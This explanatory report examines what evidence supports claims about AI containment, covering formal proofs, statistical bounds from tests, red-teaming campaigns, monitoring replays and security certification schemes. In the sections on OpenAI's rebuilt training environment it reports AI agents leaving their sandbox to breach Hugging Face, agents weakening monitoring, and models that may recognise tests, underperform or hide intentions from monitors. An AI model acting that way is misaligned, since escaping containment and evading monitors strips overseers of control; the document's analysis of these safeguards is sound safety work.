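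The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own count, but it compares two parts of one kernel, so the difference is hard to attribute to better programmers. A recent security audit fits this pattern. In its announcement of version 17.0.0, the project thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of security issues and says the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs make no guarantees about.

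### Timing channels

The project knows that the last assumption on its list is false. Programs on the same processor share its caches, so a program can sometimes learn what another has been doing by timing its own access to memory. The formal model leaves out such timing, and the project states that its confidentiality proof covers the kernel's storage channels but not timing channels. For the configurations with that proof, it demonstrates that no program can learn another's secrets through the kernel's storage, but the broader claim that no program can learn another's secrets by any means is not demonstrated.

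One countermeasure is *time protection*, in which the kernel divides some caches between programs, clears the others when it switches programs, and makes each switch last a fixed time. According to Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), researchers had implemented and measured it on ARM and x86 processors by 2019. Proving that it works has been much slower. The original plan was to extend the specification to track every memory address the kernel touches, but this caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, on top of those the team had already repaired. Sison's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) reports that a new approach has removed the main cause of the breakages, but that part of the verification remains to be done.

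### Where the faults were in verified software

If proofs work as claimed, faults in partly verified software should lie outside the verified parts. Two studies by people outside the teams that wrote the proofs can be used to check this.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. If the same program gives different results when compiled by different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

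"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six wrong-code bugs in CompCert, meaning bugs that make the compiler produce incorrect code. All six were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from a processor specification that omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, and the assembler, a separate tool, caught the resulting errors. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part, which rearranges programs to run faster. The other ten compilers tested all had bugs in that part.

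This clean result is strong evidence because Csmith had already found wrong-code errors in the commercial compilers within a few hours. So in the likelihood ratio for red teams, P(E|¬C), the chance of a clean result from a faulty compiler, was low. The result does not extend to features that Csmith left out, such as floating-point arithmetic and strings.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and documentation, simulated faults in the network and file system, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

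| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers had looked specifically for protocol bugs, over more than eight months. Chapar shows how a system can be faulty even when its proof is correct. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, so users could read outdated data. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because they caused the tools to accept incorrect programs as verified under certain conditions.

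The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded faults in operating systems and hardware, so their counts can't show that such faults are rarer than faults at the edges of a proof. The code at the edges came to only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so a list of a proof's assumptions is also a fairly good list of what to test.

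### Proofs written by AI, and a dispute over specifications

AI systems now write proofs as well as code. In one 2026 example, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing files, in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. One of its main theorems is that, for any data *x* smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

This is a useful property but a weak specification when taken alone. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also concerns only files that the program itself has compressed, whereas people receive damaged and malicious files from elsewhere. (The agents proved other properties too, about the parts of the compression format.)

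kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger stripped out the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know that the code was verified and give up early, and then had the agent attack it. In more than 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends, and a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime fault in April.

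A formal proof also assumes that the proof checker works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a fault in Lean, since fixed, that made a false proof appear checked.

Specifications can also be wrong, and people disagree about whether that counts as a bug in verified code. Cryspen, a company whose cryptographic libraries are partly verified, has been in a public dispute about this. Bhargavan (2026) wrote for the company in February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of one library, libcrux. Symbolic Software disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) ("CE Labs" is Cryspen). *Verification Theatre*, a preprint by its researcher Kobeissi (2026) last revised in June, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were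 in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs, including a proof of a false statement.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. A mistake in a specification matters to users even if it is arguably not a mistake in the code, because a program can be proved to meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. Bhargavan himself reports errors that the proofs did not catch in an older library, HACL*. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found faults in the unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

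### Proofs about the software around an AI model

A proof of isolation is attractive to AI developers because the theorem covers every program that could run inside the boundary, however cleverly the program is written. A red team's result for one AI model may not carry over to a more capable successor. An integrity theorem does carry over as long as its assumptions hold, although a more capable model may be better at finding where they don't.

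Those assumptions currently exclude much of an AI data centre. Many servers use 64-bit x86 processors, for which seL4 has a proof of functional correctness but no listed proof of integrity or confidentiality. The project's examples of unverified configurations include kernels that run on several processor cores at once and kernels that use x86 virtualisation, which lets one machine act as several. None of the verified configurations accounts for the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach, and the graphics processors used to train AI models access memory directly. The claim "our sandbox runs on a formally verified kernel" could therefore accurately describe the kernel's reputation but provide almost no evidence about the machines in use.

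Even a complete proof would cover only unauthorised connections. For the imaginary developer's cluster, it would leave the claim about the shared services unproven.

### Proofs about the AI model itself

Proving anything about the model's own behaviour is much harder, partly because nobody knows how to write the specification. The lean-zip theorem fits on one line, but there is no such formula for "the model does not help anyone carry out a cyberattack", because whether an answer helps depends on who asked, what they already knew and what they do next.

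The formal model, M, also presents a difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that engineers develop the behaviour of machine-learning systems experimentally, from examples, so they lack the detailed understanding that high assurance requires. Testing cannot make up for this where an industry demands, say, fewer than one failure in a billion uses. Bloomfield and Rushby would place little trust in the AI component and guard it with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional methods. They concede that this is difficult where the guard also needs AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on the road.

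Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues are more ambitious. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) they propose a framework with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

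The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative" because they think the understanding and assurance needed to avoid faults in AI are not feasible at present. The world model looks like a particular problem, because a world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to include people, and the seL4 team has spent years trying to include just the timing effects of a processor's caches in its proofs.

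A defender of the framework can reply that its guarantee is only relative to the world model, and that every proof about software has a similar condition. The world model also need not be exact. If it includes everything that could really happen, a limit on harm that holds in the model also holds in reality, even if the model includes things that could not happen. This reply works, but the more possibilities the world model includes, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. Eventually the system is safe mainly because it does very little.

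I think many engineers would say a better reply is to verify what the AI produces rather than the AI itself. The agents that wrote lean-zip were as opaque as any other AI system, yet Lean could check their proofs. AI has also weakened the old objection that proofs take too much labour. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

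This second reply is persuasive for outputs that have a precise specification, such as a compression program or a controller for a well-understood machine. On such tasks the two camps nearly agree, since both would put a component that engineers can verify around one that they can't. The reply doesn't help much with a general-purpose assistant, because even if proofs were easier to produce, engineers would still need a definition of harm. A developer who called such an assistant "guaranteed safe" today would be making an unproven claim.

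### What a report of a proof must state

"We have formally verified the sandbox" gives a reader almost nothing to check. A usable report has to state:

1. The theorem, in plain words and in the checker's own language. Functional correctness and confidentiality, for example, are very different claims.
2. The specification, and how people checked that it describes what users need. The seL4 project runs tests for this purpose even on verified code.
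3. The trusted components, including the proof checker, the runtime, the hardware, the compiler where no proof covers its output, and any statement that the authors took as an axiom.
4. The configuration and version covered, with evidence that the machines in service run them.
5. The unverified parts, and any tests or reviews of them.

The report also has to stay current, because a change to the code can invalidate the proof. Cryspen says it reruns its proofs before accepting any change. Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure at the boundaries of the proofs in both. The developers differed in how well they documented the scope of the proofs and in whether they reran them automatically.

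Defect notices need the same detail. When the project fixed a fault that could crash the kernel, seL4 (2025) stated that the fault affected only unverified x86 configurations with a certain virtualisation feature, in versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, and described the permissions an attacker would need. Engineers who relied on the ARM proofs could therefore tell that the fault did not affect them, and those with an affected configuration could tell that the proofs had never covered it.

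## Tests and red-teaming: what results about containment and safeguards can support

Most of the software and hardware around an AI model has not been proven secure, so developers test it. They can repeat ordinary use many times and count the failures, or they can red-team the system. Under the right conditions, many repetitions of ordinary use without a failure can support a numerical estimate of how rare failures are. A red-team exercise that finds no failures mostly shows how much effort a particular attacker spent without success.

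### From "no failure seen" to "failure is rare"

Suppose the imaginary developer runs model M on its usual training tasks 300 times on cluster C, and no run opens a connection to the public internet. How rare are such connections?

Suppose that every run has the same chance *p* of a connection and that the runs are independent. The chance that a single run has no connection is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs all have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

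If *p* were 5%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be about 2 in 10 million, so the developer can safely rule that value out. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would have given the clean result less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this upper bound is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of runs like these open a connection. To claim fewer than one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs.

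The 95% describes the test method: if the true rate were 1% or higher, at most about 5% of such tests would find no failures. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how likely the reader thought it was before the test, as with the likelihood ratio for red teams.

A training programme has many runs, so even a rate of 1% per run matters. At that rate, the chance of at least one connection in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. The table shows how many clean test runs the developer would need before the bound gave much assurance about the next 1,000.

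| Clean runs in the test | Upper bound on the failure rate per run | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 0.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

These are worst cases, because the true rate may be far below the bound. To predict future runs, the developer has to say how plausible each rate was before the test. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the chance that the next *m* runs are all clean after *n* clean runs is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 301/1,301, or about 23%.

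A single failure, meaning one connection in 300 runs, raises the upper bound from 0.99% to about 1.6%. The developer would then need about 475 runs with no more than one connection to bring the bound back below 1%.

### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why failure-free operation alone cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50-50. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to airliners, which must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

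AI developers can run large numbers of tests more easily than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. If a run lasts ten minutes, 3 million runs take 57 years on one machine but three weeks on 1,000 machines. Doing enough runs to support a claim of one in a million may therefore be feasible, but getting the test conditions right is harder.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, testers must draw their tests at random from the "operational profile", the mix of tasks and circumstances that the system meets in real use. The test environment must reproduce the real one, and the future must resemble the past. Testers also need a correct way of telling success from failure. For example, if the imaginary developer's traffic recorder is off, every run will appear free of failures.

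It is also easy to treat runs as independent when they aren't. If the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and every repetition of a task gives the same result, the developer has only ten independent observations and the upper bound is 26%.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining test results with other knowledge of the system. If an assessor who has studied the design is 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults, they say, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* clean hours likely. This could help with the isolation software and the network, which engineers can inspect and, in places, prove correct. It helps much less with the AI model, because nobody understands its workings well enough to start with that much confidence.

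### When the bound no longer applies

The failure rate *p* depends on both the system and how it is used. Suppose that one request in ten million opens a connection. In ordinary use this will almost never happen. But an attacker who discovers the request can send it every time, so *p* jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 even though the cluster hasn't changed. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their thousandth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. This violates the assumptions that the runs are independent and that *p* is constant.

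More effort can also change a tester's conclusion. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that outside testers first thought some flaws could not be exploited, then exploited them after further work. Had they stopped at their first conclusion, they would have reported in good faith that the flaws were not exploitable.

It is better to report a red team's result as an amount of effort than as a failure rate. "Six engineers with full access to the code tried for two weeks and found no way out" supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, access and time. The 3/*n* formula can't extend that claim to more capable attackers. The developer can add a safety margin by giving the testers advantages that the real attacker will lack, such as the source code or a stronger model than the one in training.

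A test result also stops applying when the configuration changes. OpenAI describes an evaluation that Irregular, an outside testing company, meant to run without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let the models reach the internet. Test results for the intended set-up would not have applied to the real one. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the company's monitoring in early October 2026. A test from September would not describe the monitoring in place after that.

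The attacker also changes, so the hypothetical developer's top-level claim applies only while M scores below a set threshold on a hacking test.

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves differently. This has happened with car emissions tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the tests, and that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the excess emissions.

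How much it matters that M can recognise a test depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the developer watches whether M chooses to leave the cluster, a model that recognises the test can behave well, and 300 runs without an escape attempt are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If the developer tells M to break out of a copy of the cluster, M already knows it is being tested, and the remaining worry is that it might not try its best. Google DeepMind's scheming evaluations try to measure whether a model has the abilities it would need for such concealment.

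### OpenAI's rebuilt training environment

OpenAI published an account of its rebuilt training environment on 23 October 2026. The account is a useful example because it contains a claim about a boundary, a description of a large red-teaming campaign and a carefully worded negative result.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it defines "a strict security boundary around the resources the agent is authorized to use" and designs its infrastructure to enforce that boundary even against sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it. This statement describes the design and does not establish whether the boundary holds.

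OpenAI's rule against live internet access is also limited in scope. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so the rule does not cover every evaluation. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI also kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Readers of OpenAI's November statement that network perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet needed to know whether "cut off" allowed for connections like these.

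Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that teams of agents, built on OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills, attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI gave the agents code and configuration details, and set them goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal boundary. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). The test was demanding because an attacker who has the code and settings starts with a considerable advantage.

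The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, including weaknesses in almost all of the remaining outside connections. OpenAI says it has fixed what they found. It resumed training on 1 October.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) reproduces a statement from OpenAI that the agents found no route to the internet that "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The agents may still have found a route that was difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would have noticed. The result therefore covers containment and monitoring combined, and an easy but visible route is tolerable only if an alert leads to the agents being stopped in time. OpenAI deserves credit for its precise wording, since a headline such as "AI agents fail to reach internet" would omit the qualifications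 about ease and concealment.

| Claim | Support that OpenAI describes | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Models in frontier training cannot reach the live internet | Network restrictions, an offline copy of the web, and attacks on copies of the infrastructure | That no route remains, and that the live environment matches the copies |
| The boundary holds against sustained, sophisticated attempts | A campaign with very large computing resources and inside knowledge | That it holds against models stronger than the attackers |
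| The flaws that the agents found are no longer a danger | Patches, tighter network rules and reports to suppliers | That every fix works and none created a new flaw |
| Monitoring covers what containment misses | No easy route that the agents could also conceal | That staff or software would stop the run soon enough |

The 3/*n* formula does not apply to this campaign because the agents found flaws, engineers changed the system in response, and the attempts were neither independent nor a sample of ordinary training. If it did apply, and each attempt took 100,000 tokens, 300 billion tokens would allow 3 million attempts, enough for a bound of one in a million.

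Diario TI also reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. There may have been fewer flaws left, or the agents may have run out of ideas. Comparing the findings of two teams working separately could help to show which explanation is right. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all flaws, there are about 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, which leaves about two. If they had only three in common, the estimate would be 100 flaws in total, and the teams would have missed 68.

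Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, can estimate the total number of flaws in a system from the overlap between two teams' findings. It underestimates the total when some flaws are hard for both teams to find, which is likely if both teams consist of agents built on the same model. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws unknown today, and it has made large red-teaming campaigns part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

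Nobody outside OpenAI has fully audited its new architecture. Diario TI notes that public records of software flaws confirm some of the work but can't show how well the whole design performs. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

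### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring on the recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Today reported that, in the test, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

Replaying an incident is sensible because OpenAI would have learned immediately if the new monitoring missed the case that prompted it. A success is less informative, because it concerns one case that the designers already knew. With *n* = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05 = 95% on the miss rate. So even if the July incident were a random sample of all possible escapes, one successful alert would only rule out a system that misses more than 95% of them.

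The recorded incident also wasn't a random sample. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Engineers who know which signals preceded a breach can build a monitor that catches them, but the next breach may not have the same signals. The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitoring, and they belonged to a particular generation of models. OpenAI says that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, so the same monitor could do worse with a model that writes less about its intentions.

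The replay measured whether the monitoring raised an alert, but containing a breach also requires stopping the run. The September incident was in effect an unplanned test of both. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the automatic stop did not work as planned and the run continued for about two and a half hours. The incident is better evidence for the alerts than the replay is, because nobody had designed the monitoring around that case, but it is also clear evidence against the automatic stop as it worked at the time.

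Counting known incidents makes monitoring look better than it is, because the count leaves out any escape that the monitoring missed and nobody noticed in some other way.

The times also need to be measured from the same starting point. OpenAI's target is an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, while the replay figure of about 30 minutes is measured from the agents' escape. A monitor that took three hours to notice an escape and then alerted staff within a minute would meet OpenAI's target, even though the alert came about three hours after the escape.

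OpenAI could make the replay considerably stronger. The Straits Times reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. If it has recordings of those incidents, it could withhold some from the people who build the monitoring and use them as a test. If the monitoring caught all of 100 suitable cases, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 3%. The test should also include recordings of ordinary work to count false alarms, because staff who receive hundreds a day will soon respond more slowly.

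### Proxy tests

A proxy test measures something convenient in place of what matters. Developers can't let a model act freely on the internet to see what damage it does, so they give it hacking exercises on practice machines. They can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they ask the model questions about laboratory work. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes how such evaluations before release inform decisions about release conditions and the design of safeguards. Those decisions can therefore depend heavily on how well a proxy matches what it stands for.

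| What the test measured | What it supports | What people often conclude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M scored low on a set of hacking exercises | M did badly on those exercises with those tools | M cannot break out of cluster C | Evidence that breaking out needs the skills tested, and that M did its best |
| Agents attacked a copy of the cluster and failed | The copy withstood those agents | The live cluster would withstand them | A comparison of the copy's settings with the live ones |
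| Testers failed to defeat one safeguard with the others switched off | That safeguard withstood those testers | The whole system is secure | A test of all the layers together, including attacks that go around the safeguard |
| A model answered few questions about pathogens correctly | The model lacked that knowledge or did not show it | The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | Evidence that such help requires the knowledge tested |

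The statement in the third column of each row could be true, but the developer needs a further claim to support it. An assurance case should present that claim as a side-claim with its own evidence.

A low score is most useful when the test covers a step that an attacker cannot avoid. If every way out of the cluster requires finding a flaw in the isolation software, and M can't find even simple flaws in similar software, M probably can't get out. The inference fails if there is a way out that doesn't require this skill, such as a badly configured service. A high score is weaker evidence that M can get out, because M may find flaws easily but lack another skill it needs.

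The test also has to measure the model's best performance. A model that scores 10% with a plain instruction might score 40% with better tools and several attempts. If the model will have those tools in training, the lower score is weak evidence of what it could do there.

Switching safeguards off is a legitimate way to test them. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute model versions with certain guardrails removed, and let it disable some protections to examine the others. A successful attack under these conditions shows how much the complete system depends on the protections that were off, but it does not show that the complete system would have failed.

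A developer can check a proxy against the real target where data on both exist. Suppose the imaginary developer gave six earlier models the hacking exercises and also had them attack a copy of the cluster. If the low-scoring models never got out and the high-scoring ones often did, the exercises have some value as a proxy. But six models are a small sample, and the next model may have a different mix of skills.

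### What a test report has to disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures and how this relates to the threat, how they built and scored it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, how the results compare with a baseline such as human performance, and how they interpreted the results. Most of these questions also apply to containment tests, although STREAM was not written for them. For a test of a boundary, the question about the model's best performance becomes one about the attackers' best performance.

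The AI Security Institute's 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse is closer to an assurance case. A developer should first state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough. Stating the requirement first matters because a developer who writes it after seeing the results can choose one that the system meets.

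For the imaginary developer, a usable report of the red-team test might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model M as of 10 February; the isolation software version in use on cluster C that day |
| Configuration | A copy of the cluster with all monitoring on. Two differences from the live cluster, listed in an annex |
| Attackers | Six engineers who have found similar flaws before, and agents built on a stronger model than M. All had the source code. In a trial they found nine of ten planted flaws |
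| Effort | 60 working days by the engineers and 40,000 attempts by the agents, from 12 starting points |
| Stopping rule | Set in advance: stop on 26 February, whatever the result |
| Failures | Two connections, both from machines with outdated settings. Three attempts with an unclear outcome |
| Fixes | Correct settings installed on all 1,000 machines on 20 February |
| Retests | Both successful attacks repeated on 21 February and blocked. Five more days of new attacks, with no connection |
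| Not tested | Attacks with help from a member of staff |

The stopping rule is the easiest item to leave out of a report, and it can change what a result means. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% per run. A batch of 300 runs then has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it has no failures. A team that runs ten such batches and reports only the best one has about a 40% chance of having a clean batch to report. Someone who reads about that batch alone will conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. If the report gives a fixed stopping rule and a full count of runs, the reader can see that there were nine other batches.

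Fixes create a similar problem. The developer changed the settings on 20 February, so the clean runs from before that date tested a different configuration. The developer can count those runs only by arguing that the change could not have affected their results. Repeating the two successful attacks shows that those attacks no longer work, but the five days of new attacks are needed to look for variations on them and for flaws that the fix introduced.

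The report should also include attempts with unclear outcomes. If the recorder failed during three attempts, a cautious reader will count them as possible breaches. A developer who omits them without saying so is assuming that no breach occurred.

Very little of the table would help attackers, although a developer may reasonably object that a full report would. The public version can give the number of failures, their severity and whether a retest confirmed the fixes, while the technical details go only to the regulator or an outside reviewer. Details of a flaw in widely used software should stay private until its users have had time to install the fix.

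## Certificates and audits: how assessors record conditions, exceptions and remaining weaknesses

An outside reviewer who has seen a full test report can publish a short verdict for people who haven't. Buyers of chips, operating systems and cloud services have relied on such verdicts for decades. The verdict is often a single word, such as "pass" or "satisfied", and its conditions are in other documents that fewer people read. Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3, the US government's control assessments and SOC 2 are schemes from outside AI that have set places to record what the assessors assumed, left out or found lacking.

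### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smartcards to operating systems. A vendor applies for a certificate, a laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority issues the certificate. Germany's authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), publishes a report with the certificate and the detailed results. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

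The vendor supplies the central document, the *security target*. It describes the *target of evaluation* (what the evaluators will examine), the threats, the assumptions and the security functions the target must perform. Vendors often start from a standard template for their type of product, but they still have a lot of influence over the claim.

Common Criteria (2022) allows the target of evaluation to be only part of a product, provided vendors don't present the result as an evaluation of the whole. The difference has legal consequences under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the whole product throughout its life. A manufacturer with a certificate from the EU's scheme, which BSI describes as built on Common Criteria, may benefit from a presumption that the product conforms to the Act. But CEN-CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, warn in webinar slides that the certificate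 may cover only part of the product. In that case, the manufacturer can't claim the presumption until it addresses what the certificate leaves out.

The certificate also applies only to an *evaluated configuration*. Some of an operating system's many options would violate its security requirements, so the instructions for the evaluated version allow only certain settings. A customer who turns on any other option is using a configuration that the assessors did not evaluate.

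The assumptions about the environment deserve the closest reading. A security target separates the protective measures that belong to the target of evaluation from those that belong to its surroundings. Evaluators check only the first group, and Common Criteria has them assume that the second is correct. One example in the standard is the assumption that administrators do not behave maliciously. A customer can write penalties for malicious behaviour into staff contracts, but the evaluators won't check whether it has done so.

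Some assumptions exclude most of the attacks a product is likely to face. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose certification report states that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network interface, where many buyers would expect an attack. An earlier critic made a similar objection to a certified version of Windows, whose evaluation assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions.

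The imaginary developer could get a certificate for its isolation software in the same way. The security target would list two conditions on the environment: operators configure every machine as designed, and no shared service offers a route to the internet. The evaluators would check neither condition, so two of the three sub-claims about containment would still be assumptions even if the certificate were accurate.

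### Exploitable and residual vulnerabilities

Common Criteria has an unusually precise way of classifying remaining weaknesses, based on *attack potential*, a measure of the effort an attack requires. This measure takes into account the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and the time and opportunity the attack needs. The vendor states how much attack potential the product should withstand.

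An *exploitable* vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to violate the security requirements in the product's intended environment. A *residual* vulnerability is one that an attacker could exploit only with greater attack potential than expected in that environment. A product with a known exploitable vulnerability should fail the evaluation, but a product with residual vulnerabilities can pass.

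Whether a flaw is classed as residual or exploitable depends on the claim. The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A flaw that only a specialist with a well-equipped laboratory can exploit might be residual in a product evaluated at level 2, where the expected attacker has only basic attack potential, but exploitable at level 5, where the expected attacker has high attack potential.

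A short or empty list of residual vulnerabilities is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that few exist or that evaluators didn't look for them. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators don't have to look for vulnerabilities beyond the stated attack potential, and the procedure tends to disregard attacks two or more steps above it.

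In a cluster that trains AI models, a flaw can also change from residual to exploitable while the cluster stays the same. A flaw that model M is too unskilled to exploit in March is residual, but it becomes exploitable if M has improved enough by May. An AI developer therefore can't treat the attacker's ability as fixed, as a Common Criteria laboratory can for the purpose of an evaluation.

The certificate itself records very little of this. A certificate that BSI (2026) issued for an Infineon smartcard chip lists the chip versions, the laboratory, the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.5) and the evaluation assurance level (EAL 5, with additions). An EAL is a standard package of things for evaluators to examine. A higher level means more scrutiny of the claim, but the claim itself may still be modest. Janovsky and colleagues point out that even the highest levels require formal verification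 only of the specification, not the implementation.

### FIPS 140-3: tested or vendor-affirmed

FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and the US and Canadian governments jointly run the programme that validates it.

The programme distinguishes what a laboratory tested from what the vendor only affirms. If a laboratory tested a software module on one operating system and one type of processor, the vendor can run it on others and affirm that it still works as validated. The programme permits this but makes no statement about whether the module operates correctly or how strong its keys are in those environments. Vendors can also affirm that they have implemented certain approved cryptographic methods for which the programme has no test.

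In the terms used for the imaginary developer's file, the tested environments count as demonstrated and the vendor-affirmed ones as claimed. An AI developer could easily make the same distinction. If engineers have tested the isolation software on cluster C and installed the same software on cluster D, the developer can report "tested on C, developer-affirmed on D", which is more informative than "deployed on all clusters" and requires no extra testing.

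A FIPS certificate can also contain caveats. A common one is that the validation applies only when the module operates in its approved mode, since many modules have other functions that the standard doesn't approve. Another is that there is no assurance about the strength of the keys the module generates, for example because the module depends on random data from outside. The certificate covers only the module, so a phone or server that contains a validated module can still use it badly. Vendors sometimes advertise such products as "FIPS compliant", which isn't a validation status.

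### US control assessments: findings, plans and a signature

US federal agencies choose security controls for their systems from a catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. A companion document, SP 800-53A, sets out how to assess each control and breaks it into small statements. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and run tests, then mark each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

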